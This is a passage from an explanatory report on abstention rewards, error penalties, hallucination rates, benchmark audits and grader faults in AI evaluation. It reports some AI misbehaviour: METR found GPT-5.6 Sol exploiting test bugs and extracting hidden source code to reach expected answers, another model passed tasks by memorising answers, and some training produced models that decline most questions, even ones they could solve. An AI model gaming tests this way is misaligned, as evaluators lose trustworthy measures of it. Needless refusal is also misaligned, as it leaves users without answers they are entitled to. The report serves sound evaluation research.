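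Moon's results show that a high abstention rate is poor evidence that a model is following the stated threshold. They don't show that stated thresholds are useless for the best systems, because Moon's models are small by current standards and Kalai and colleagues' frontier models did respond to the threshold. An evaluator can check whether a model follows the threshold by asking the same questions at several thresholds and reporting how coverage changes, how many decisions reverse, and how accurate the remaining answers are.

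### Training with a three-way reward

Using the points as a reward has a larger effect, as *TruthRL*'s comparison of the three-way reward (1, 0, −1) with a binary one shows. The results below are for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, when the model could also use retrieved documents:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
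| After the binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| After the three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Training with the three-way reward instead of the binary reward led to 3.7 fewer right answers and about 20 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. If a right answer earns 1 point, the three-way reward is the better choice when a wrong answer should lose more than about 0.18 points. The starting model and training data were the same, so this is strong evidence that the reward caused the difference.

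Three-way training can lower accuracy. Without retrieved documents, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy across four benchmarks fell from 22.7% to 18.6% after the training. Its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%, mostly because it abstained on more than two thirds of the questions.

*TruthRL* also tries different rewards for abstaining. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 correspond to confidence thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The Llama model abstained more often as the reward rose, on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions. *TruthRL* concludes that 0 is best, but it judges the models by right answers minus wrong ones, which sets the error penalty at 1. At a penalty of 3, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores about 3, against about −2 for the model trained with 0. The best training reward therefore depends on how heavily errors should be penalised in use.

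Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty more widely in a method they call reinforced hesitation. They trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics. The scores below follow from their reported rates, with 100 for a model that gets everything right:

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 5 | Score, L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 77 | 32 | −25 |
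| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 81 | 56 | 25 |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 60 | 49 | 35 |

Training with a penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors and lost only one right answer per 100 problems. A penalty of 10 reduced the errors further, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems. Compared with the penalty of 1, it gave about 25 fewer right answers and 3.5 fewer wrong ones per 100 problems. That trade is worthwhile only if an error deserves a penalty of more than about 7 points. Many developers would probably do better with the penalty of 1.

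On logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth, the same method with a penalty of 20 trained a small Qwen model to abstain every time. With a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles after 80 training steps. By step 300 it abstained on only about 10% of them, while still declining nearly all the hard ones. A developer who had stopped at step 80 would have wrongly concluded that the penalty was too high.

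Training on examples of "I don't know" can cause a similar collapse. *TruthRL* compares its method with R-Tuning, in which researchers find questions that the model never answers correctly and train it to decline them. On a test of school mathematics, the resulting Llama model abstained on 91.3% of problems and solved 2.4%, while the original model had solved 83%. The training questions were factual, so the model seems to have learned to decline questions in general, including problems it could solve.

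Abstentions are more useful if another system can take over. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each question to their most cautious model first, then passed it to a less cautious one whenever a model abstained. On the mathematics problems, this sequence reached 90.0% accuracy with an average of 1.58 attempts per problem. But its last model had no penalty for errors, so the sequence again answered nearly everything. A hospital might prefer to pass the remaining questions to a person.

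### Training with a reward for stated confidence

A reward based on the Brier score penalises the gap between a model's stated confidence and the result. The model can keep answering, and the user decides whether to rely on each answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* tests this on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure.

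After ordinary training for correctness, Qwen2.5-7B answered 63.0% of these questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.37. Training with the confidence reward left accuracy almost unchanged, at 62.1%, and reduced calibration error to 0.03. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence had a much smaller effect, reducing its calibration error only to 0.34.

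The improvement was smaller on unfamiliar material. Across six other datasets, the calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.40 before any training. That average gap of 21 percentage points is still too large for someone who wants to act only on answers at least 90% likely to be right. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers when only one could be correct.

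A model can also be well calibrated without separating its right answers from its wrong ones, like the forecaster who announces the average chance of rain every morning. A threshold depends on that separation, which was useful but modest in the experiment. A randomly chosen right answer had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

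Mohamadi and colleagues compared the two approaches directly on mathematics. When errors carried no penalty, a confidence-trained model that answered only when its stated probability was above the threshold did as well as reinforced hesitation. When errors were penalised, the models trained for particular penalties scored higher, especially at high penalties.

### One model for several penalties

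To avoid training and maintaining a separate model for each penalty, researchers have tried to train one model that adjusts to a penalty stated in the prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues found that such a model's behaviour changed in the right direction but only weakly, and that it did not match the separate models.

Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on examples showing when to answer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds did answer fewer questions as the threshold rose, from 64% at 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. Adding the line "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt removed most of the first version's caution, raising the share of questions it answered at a threshold of 0.75 from 1% to more than 90%.

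In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning with thresholds of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9 in the prompt. In some runs the reward used the threshold stated in the prompt, and in others it always used 0.75. Matching the reward to the prompt raised the average score in two of the three pairs of runs and lowered it in the third, so the result is inconclusive. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of questions answered by only about 2 percentage points, whichever reward the model was trained with.

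Terven and colleagues identify one reason this kind of training is difficult. Their reward is 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. At a threshold of 0.6, a right answer earns 0.4 and a wrong one −0.6. At 0.9, they earn 0.1 and −0.9. The gap is 1 in both cases. The training method compares each attempt with the average of the others, so if the model answers in all eight attempts at a question, the threshold doesn't affect what it learns. The threshold matters only when the model abstains in some attempts and answers in others. A model that almost never abstains at the start therefore has few opportunities to learn what the threshold means.

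### Applying a threshold outside the model

A developer can avoid this problem by letting the model answer every question and having a separate program decide which answers to show. The simplest version asks the model whether its own answer is correct and records the probability it assigns to "true". The developer corrects these probabilities by comparing them with the model's accuracy on questions with known answers, then shows only answers whose corrected probability is above the threshold. Raising the threshold never makes the filter show more answers, so the developer has the control that was missing with Moon's models.

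Terven and colleagues compared this filter with a learned selector, a copy of the model trained to judge whether a given answer to a question is correct. The selector learned from 8,000 answers to 2,000 questions. The table averages results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, and always abstaining scores 0:

| Method | TriviaQA, answered | TriviaQA, wrong among answers | TriviaQA score | NQ-Open score |
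|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the threshold in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Train the model on matching rewards | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | −0.023 |
| Filter by the model's corrected probability | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
| Filter by the learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | −0.012 |

On average across the two thresholds, the selector showed more answers than the simple filter on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and a smaller share of its answers were wrong. At 0.65, both methods answered about 40% of the questions, but 16.2% of the selector's answers were wrong, compared with 23.0% of the filter's. At 0.85, the simple filter showed 2 of 2,000 answers, while the selector showed 20.9%, of which 11.3% were wrong.

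The selector learned a better ranking of the answers from the content of the questions and answers, so its advantage doesn't come only from having more labelled examples. When Terven and colleagues used the same 8,000 examples to correct the original probabilities, the filter did no better than before, because this kind of correction can change the probabilities but not the order of the answers. The selector's three training runs took less than two hours, compared with nearly 24 hours for the 12 reinforcement learning runs.

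On NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine, every method scored lower than always abstaining. At a threshold of 0.65, no more than 35% of displayed answers should be wrong, but 45.7% of the answers the selector displayed were wrong. Terven and colleagues had fitted the selector and corrected its probabilities only on TriviaQA. Grading errors may also explain part of the shortfall. After the researchers corrected a sample of grades by hand, the selector's score on NQ-Open was close enough to zero that the difference could be due to chance.

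Moon found the same weakness with a simpler filter. When Moon corrected the probabilities on TriviaQA and applied them to PopQA, whose subjects range from famous to obscure, the filter also scored worse than always abstaining at a threshold of 0.75. When the correction was made on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the filter abstained too often. On OLMo 3, the filter needed more than 100 labelled questions to beat always abstaining at the 0.75 threshold, and it did very badly without any correction.

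A developer who uses an external threshold therefore needs labelled questions that resemble the ones users ask, and has to collect new ones when the users or subjects change. The filter also can't improve the answers. If the model knows little about a subject, even a perfect filter would leave most questions unanswered.

### Deployed products

Many companies sell products that search a customer's documents and have a language model answer from what they find. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three of these products, from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai. All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, but they published their records so that others can check the results.

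In their test, do Rosario and colleagues gave each product the same 1,000 documents and asked it 1,000 factual questions three times. For 18 questions, the documents turned out not to contain the answer. The researchers call these questions canaries and count any answer to one as a violation, because the product is supposed to answer only from its documents. They did not tell the products how they would score the answers.

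The products were nearly equally accurate when they answered, at 97.0% to 98.0%, but they differed greatly in how often they answered canary trials. Google's product answered 53 of its 54, OpenAI's 12 and CustomGPT.ai's 9. Google's was right in 33 of those 53, presumably because its model had learned the facts in training. An ordinary accuracy test would count those 33 answers as correct, although the same behaviour could produce made-up answers when a customer asks about a private contract.

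CustomGPT.ai's product seems to be cautious largely because of a rule about retrieval. Apart from the canaries, it declined 289 times, and in 258 of those its search had returned no citations. Google's product received some text from its search on nearly every question and almost always answered. Unlike Google's and OpenAI's products, CustomGPT.ai's had no explicit instruction to decline when the documents lacked the answer.

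Do Rosario and colleagues scored each wrong answer at −4 and also ranked the products at other penalties. OpenAI's product came first at every penalty, but CustomGPT.ai's overtook Google's when the penalty rose from 4 to 9. This happens only if factually correct answers to canaries are treated as errors. If those answers count as correct, Google's product stays ahead at a penalty of 9, scoring about 0.70 to CustomGPT.ai's 0.67. The stricter rule makes sense for a customer who needs every answer to come from the documents, but a customer who only wants true answers would rank the two products differently.

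### What a hallucination rate measures

Published hallucination rates are hard to compare because they use different definitions. One common rate divides wrong answers by all questions, and another divides them by the questions the system tried to answer. In AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, the AI model comparison company Artificial Analysis divides wrong answers by all the questions the model didn't get right, including those it abstained on. HalluHard, a benchmark of longer conversations, requires models to cite sources and checks whether the sources support their claims.

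We can calculate several of these rates for the systems that Do Rosario and colleagues tested, which included OpenAI's GPT-5.4 without any documents:

| System | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of questions attempted | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | Canaries answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, with documents | 1.9% | 2.0% | 37% | 22.2% |
| Google, with documents | 3.0% | 3.0% | 94% | 98.1% |
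| CustomGPT.ai, with documents | 2.2% | 2.5% | 17% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4, no documents | 55.4% | 66.0% | 78% | – |

Under AA-Omniscience's definition, Google's product has a higher hallucination rate than GPT-5.4 without documents, even though it gives wrong answers about one eighteenth as often. The rate describes what a system does when it lacks the right answer but doesn't measure how often this happens, so a developer choosing a product needs both figures.

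A rate can also fall for reasons other than better scoring. OpenAI's product in this test runs on GPT-5.4 too. Giving that model documents and a search tool reduced its wrong answers from 55.4% of questions to 1.9%, with no change to the scores used in its training. Between model generations, developers typically change the training data, the model's size, the amount of reasoning, the search tools and the default instructions, as well as the rewards, which they rarely publish.

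*TruthRL*'s comparison avoids this difficulty by changing the reward while keeping the starting model and data the same. To show that scoring improved a commercial model, its developer would have to run a similar comparison, training two copies that differ only in their rewards and testing both on the same questions with the same tools.

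## Checking the answer key and the grader

Even a comparison between two copies of one model depends on correct grading. The answer key may be wrong, the question may omit something the key requires, or the grader may misread a good reply. Under binary grading, a right answer graded against a wrong key loses one point. With an error penalty of L, it loses 1 + L points.

### How to carry out an audit

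An auditor starts by choosing which items to check. With a random sample, the auditor can estimate the share of faulty items in the whole test. If 10 of 100 randomly chosen items are faulty, the true share probably lies between about 5% and 18%. But expert time is expensive, so auditors often check items that look suspicious, such as questions that strong systems keep failing. They find more faults per hour this way, but the resulting percentage applies only to the suspicious items.

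Next, several people who know the subject solve each item without seeing the key, because a reviewer who reads the key first may find reasons to accept it. Where their answers differ from the key, they work out why and record the type of fault, which determines the repair. If only the key or the grader was wrong, the auditor can re-mark the existing answers, but if the question was wrong, the systems have to answer a corrected version.

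Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records both repairs. Epoch AI is a research organisation that maintains FrontierMath, a collection of several hundred very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. In January 2026 it found faults affecting two problems in Tier 4, the hardest group. One fault was in the grader, so Epoch AI re-marked the old answers and found that five model configurations had solved that problem. The second fault was in the other problem's statement, so Epoch AI gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and two configurations solved it.

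One problem is worth about 2 percentage points in a set of 48. Leaving out the weaker models was a sensible way to save resources, but it meant a model that scored 9% couldn't gain those points. Epoch AI also found a misstated problem in its public examples. Several models had correctly answered the question as printed, which wasn't the question its writers had meant to ask.

The last step is to publish the corrected scores with a new version number and a record of the changes. Otherwise readers may compare a new model's score on the repaired test with an old model's score on the faulty one.

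### What three audits found

Three audits published in 2026 found faults in a large share of the items they examined. They chose those items in different ways, so their headline percentages are not comparable:

| Benchmark | Items chosen for close review | Faulty share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, which OpenAI's o3 often failed | At least 16.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731, which an automated filter flagged | 27.4% or 34.1%, depending on the reviewers |
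| FrontierMath | AI-assisted review of the benchmark, then human review | 42% |

SWE-bench takes its problems from repairs that programmers made to open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the fault and the code from before the repair. It passes if its repair satisfies a set of tests that it can't see. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers check each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

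OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check. OpenAI selected the 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct repair didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a valid repair that used another name failed.
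- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. For example, one problem came from a repair that fixed three faults, but its description covered only one of them.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, not to all of SWE-bench Verified. At least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16.4%, are broken, and the audit can't show how many of the 362 it didn't cover are. Because OpenAI chose problems that o3 had failed, it was likely to find tests that reject good repairs and unlikely to find tests that accept bad ones, which a model tends to pass.

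If no model could solve the 82 faulty problems honestly, the highest honest score would be about 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which seems suspiciously close. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the project's release history.

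OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per problem to test what they had memorized. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement. Memorizing the answer can let a model pass a problem that a better programmer would fail.

OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation. An automated filter, applied to the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Researchers using AI agents that could run the code judged 200 of these broken. In a parallel review, engineers working in groups of five per task judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the whole benchmark is broken, which is between the two results.

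Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely. If one in 20 of them is broken, that adds about 22 broken tasks, or 3 percentage points. On the other hand, engineers who see only suspicious tasks may become too ready to find fault. Mixing some unflagged tasks in with the flagged ones would have helped with both problems.

Faulty tasks can raise a model's score as well as lower it, because some broken tasks can still be passed. One model had passed 80.3% of the public tasks, although by the lower count only 72.6% were sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some tests were too weak to detect an incomplete repair. The engineers named this fault most often for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

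The FrontierMath figure needs no extrapolation, because Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones across all the tiers, or 147 of the original 350. Some of the errors may have been in the wording rather than the answer, so the share of wrong keys could be lower. Any errors the review missed would add to the total.

The number of known errors in a benchmark depends mostly on how hard people have looked for them. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems, yet the benchmark's maintainers still badly underestimated the errors. In late 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and conservatively estimated the error rate at 10%. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, the figure was 42%.

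OpenAI has an interest in all three benchmarks because its models compete on them. It also funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Outsiders can at least check the examples from the coding audits, since the tasks are public.

### Why a stricter penalty needs a cleaner key

Suppose that a share e of the keys is wrong, and that a system gives the right answer to every question. It earns 1 point on each question with a sound key and loses L on each of the others, so its average score is

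(1 − e) − eL

This is zero when e = 1/(1 + L), which equals 1 − t. The table gives this perfect system's score on 100 questions:

| Wrong keys | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 | L = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 98 | 96 | 90 | 0 |
| 5% | 95 | 90 | 80 | 50 | −400 |
| 10% | 90 | 80 | 60 | 0 | −900 |
| 42% | 58 | 16 | −68 | −320 | −4,100 |

If 10% of the keys are wrong and the penalty is 9, a system that is always right scores 90 − 90 = 0 on 100 questions, the same as one that never answers. A very good but imperfect system does worse. The cautious system in the earlier example scored 30 at this penalty, with 57 right answers and 3 wrong ones. With those wrong keys, the grader accepts about 51.3 of its right answers and penalises 8.7 answers in all, so its score falls to −27.

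A system trained on such marks learns the wrong threshold too. If a fraction e of the keys are wrong and an answer has probability p of being right, the grader accepts it with a probability of only p(1 − e). Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining only if p is above t/(1 − e), where t is the intended threshold. With 10% wrong keys, a threshold of 0.75 becomes 0.83. A threshold of 0.9 becomes 1, so the system should never answer.

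Wrong keys also reward memorisation, and penalising wrong answers increases that reward. If 10% of the keys are wrong, a system that has memorised the key scores 100 under binary grading, and one that gives the true answer every time scores 90. With a penalty of 9 for each answer marked wrong, they score 100 and 0.

This complicates Kalai and colleagues' proposal to add error penalties to existing benchmarks. If the tests for all 82 faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified reject correct repairs, even a perfect programmer would score below zero at any penalty above about 5. Maintainers should probably audit a benchmark first and then apply heavy penalties only to items on which independent reviewers agree.

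The threshold for the lift's load limit was 0.99, so a perfect system would score above zero only if fewer than 1% of the keys were wrong. To be 95% confident that the keys meet that standard, an auditor would have to check about 300 randomly chosen items and find no errors.

### Graders that reject right answers

Even with a correct answer key, a grader can mark a right answer wrong because it is worded differently. Terven and colleagues graded factual answers by exact matching, which accepts a reply only if it matches a listed answer, ignoring small differences in form. They then reviewed 150 replies. Of the 62 that exact matching had marked wrong, 40 were correct, 19 were wrong and 3 were unclear. All 64 that it had marked correct were correct.

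The researchers deliberately balanced the sample across types of reply and say it can't give an overall error rate, so these counts don't show that exact matching wrongly rejects two thirds of the answers it marks as errors. The review also wasn't fully blind, because ChatGPT proposed the labels and the one human reviewer could see the accepted answers. The review does show that the grader's errors ran in one direction. The main comparison on TriviaQA held because the errors affected both methods about equally, and the selector's advantage over the simpler filter changed only from 0.0183 to 0.0180.

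AI judges can do much better on short factual answers. Moon labelled 240 randomly chosen replies without knowing which model had written them or how the graders had marked them, and a Claude model labelled them separately. The main AI grader agreed with the final labels on 97.1% of replies and a second AI grader on 95.4%. A simple program that matched names and looked for abstention phrases agreed on 83.8%. On 60 further replies where the main AI grader and the program disagreed, the AI grader was right on 86.7% and the program on 10.0%.

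Moon also repeated the analysis with the simple program as the grader, which changed the outcome of two of the seven planned tests on the main models. One of the two tested whether a model's decisions to answer were consistent with its stated confidence.

Graders also have to decide what counts as an abstention. A reply might begin "I'm not certain" and then give a name. Moon compared a grader that judged the whole reply with a rule that looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence. For one model at a threshold of 0.75, this choice alone made a difference of 0.273 points per question. An evaluator who wants to reward abstention should check how abstentions are identified as carefully as how answers are marked right or wrong.

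High agreement on trivia doesn't carry over to harder subjects. Omni-MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, has its own AI judge, Omni-Judge. When experts examined the cases on which Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini disagreed, they found Omni-Judge wrong 96.4% of the time. This comparison can't reveal mistakes that both judges made. As a precaution, Terven and colleagues tested an AI judge on 56 difficult invented cases in an earlier phase of their work. It got 44 right (79%), below the 90% they required, and they did not use it.

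### How a lenient judge lowers the threshold

A judge that accepts wrong answers does a different kind of damage. Suppose it accepts every right answer and also a share f of the wrong ones. An answer with a probability p of being right then has a probability of p + (1 − p)f of earning the point. Answering pays when this exceeds t, which means when

p > (t − f)/(1 − f)

If f is 0.3, an intended threshold of 0.75 falls to 0.45/0.7, or about 0.64. The table shows other cases:

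| Intended threshold | f = 0.1 | f = 0.3 | f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (L = 1) | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 0.75 (L = 3) | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 (L = 9) | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.8 |

When f, the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, reaches the intended confidence threshold, guessing always raises the expected score, however little the system knows. A heavier penalty for wrong answers makes the threshold less sensitive to a lenient grader but makes errors in the answer key more damaging. A designer who raises the penalty should therefore worry more about right answers that the grader rejects.

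The two faults can even hide each other. If the judge also rejects a share g of right answers, the threshold becomes (t − f)/(1 − f − g). With f at 0.3 and g at 0.1, the threshold returns to exactly 0.75. The system then has the intended incentive on average, although the judge accepts 30% of its wrong answers.

A judge can agree with the experts on most answers and still be very lenient. If 90% of the answers in a test are right, a judge that accepts everything agrees with the experts 90% of the time, although f is 1. An auditor should measure f and g separately, by giving the judge plausible wrong answers as well as right ones. The wrong answers should include some from the systems under test, because f may change during training. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on rewards for convincing answers, people accepted more of its wrong answers. If training raised f from 0.3 to 0.6, the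 threshold would fall from 0.64 to 0.375.

A judge may also favour a reply for reasons unrelated to correctness, such as being listed first, being longer, or coming from a model in the judge's own family. The auditor can test for each bias by changing only the relevant feature, for example by swapping the order of the options. Moon presented the options in both orders when asking models whether their own answers were correct, and averaged the results. Moon's main grader came from the same family as three of the additional models in the study, so a second grader from another company was useful. The two AI graders agreed on correctness for 98.2% of the replies that both treated as attempts, though they may share a bias.

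In mathematics, a program can sometimes replace the judge. Lean is a programming language for proofs, and a computer can check every step of a proof written in it. When Epoch AI announced a collection of 68 problems for this kind of test, it noted that the result is reliable only if the problem has been translated into Lean correctly. An existing project had translated 50 of the problems, and Epoch AI had an AI system translate the other 18, which it warns may contain errors. The program removes almost all doubt about the proof, but someone still has to check that the Lean version matches the original problem.

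### Scoring an attempt that breaks the rules

Even when the key and the grader work as intended, the score can depend heavily on a convention. The clearest example is METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a test of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

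METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
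|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring how much permitted work a model completes. This may underestimate ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the task properly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out may bias the estimate, because models may cheat most on tasks they find hard. In this case, it also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

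The choice also affects Sol's ranking. Transformer points out that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

OpenAI supplied those other scores, and its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says this review changed none of its conclusions. Closing the loopholes and running the tasks again would give better evidence. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so an evaluator should test that too.

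Routine conventions also matter, such as how to score a question when the model's server fails. In its earlier FrontierMath tests, Epoch AI retried failed requests to Gemini 3 Pro at least ten times, then marked 10 of the 290 questions in the lower tiers as incorrect for this reason. Under binary grading, this can lower the model's accuracy by at most 3.4 percentage points. With a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer, the model would lose a further 31 points per 100 questions, although it gave no wrong answers to those ten. Recording them as abstentions would avoid the penalty. A maintainer who introduces a penalty should settle such rules before seeing any results.

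### Whether a benchmark measures what it claims

A test can have a perfect key and a fair grader and still measure the wrong thing. A test has construct validity if its scores reflect the quality it is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found weaknesses in the definitions of what was being measured, the choice of tasks and the scoring, and they argue that these weaknesses undermine claims based on the scores.

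The coding audit shows that a test can become less valid without changing. OpenAI concluded that progress on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. Repairing the 82 faulty problems would not fix this, because the models would still have memorised the rest. OpenAI prefers tasks that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade. This reduces the risk of memorisation, but it costs more and still depends on people noticing convincing mistakes.

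FrontierMath uses binary grading, so a buyer shouldn't treat a high score as evidence that the model can be trusted when it claims to have a solution.

A maintainer can reduce such misreadings by writing down what a high score should predict, then checking that prediction outside the test. If a medical benchmark is meant to measure safe advice, models with higher scores should give fewer harmful answers when people use them, and correcting more answer keys won't help if they don't.

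### When rankings survive a faulty test

An imperfect benchmark can still rank systems correctly, and most people use benchmarks to compare systems. If the errors in the answer key are random, every system loses about the same share of its right answers. With 10% of the key wrong, systems with true accuracies of 80% and 70% score 72% and 63%. The gap is smaller, so detecting it takes more questions, but the better system still comes first.

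The FrontierMath correction supports this. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models after the correction, but their ranking stayed similar. The correction affected 42% of the problems, so this is fairly strong evidence that a ranking under binary grading can change little despite many errors. However, this is only one benchmark, and its models differed widely in ability.

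The defence is much weaker once errors carry a penalty. Suppose that one system answers all 100 questions and gets 98 right, while another answers only 50 and gets them all right:

| System | L = 0, sound key | L = 0, 10% wrong keys | L = 9, sound key | L = 9, 10% wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 100, 98 right | 98 | 88.2 | 80 | −18 |
| Answers 50, 50 right | 50 | 45 | 50 | 0 |

Under binary grading, the wrong keys don't change the systems' ranking. At a penalty of 9, they reverse it, even though they are randomly distributed, because the first system answers twice as many of the questions with wrong keys.

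Rankings can also be wrong under binary grading if the faults aren't random. Wrong keys may be most common on hard questions, where experts make more mistakes. Suppose a test has 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones. One system gets 78 easy and 2 hard questions right, and another gets 74 and 16, so the second is 10 points better. But if 15 of the 20 hard keys are wrong, the expected scores are 78.5 and 78, and the weaker system scores slightly higher. The order can also change if one system has memorised the key or the judge favours its style.

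Some decisions depend on the score itself rather than the ranking. OpenAI uses coding evaluations when deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, and a hospital needs to know how often a system is wrong about doses. If a faulty test understates every model's ability by the same amount, the ranking will be correct, but all of the models may look safer than they are.
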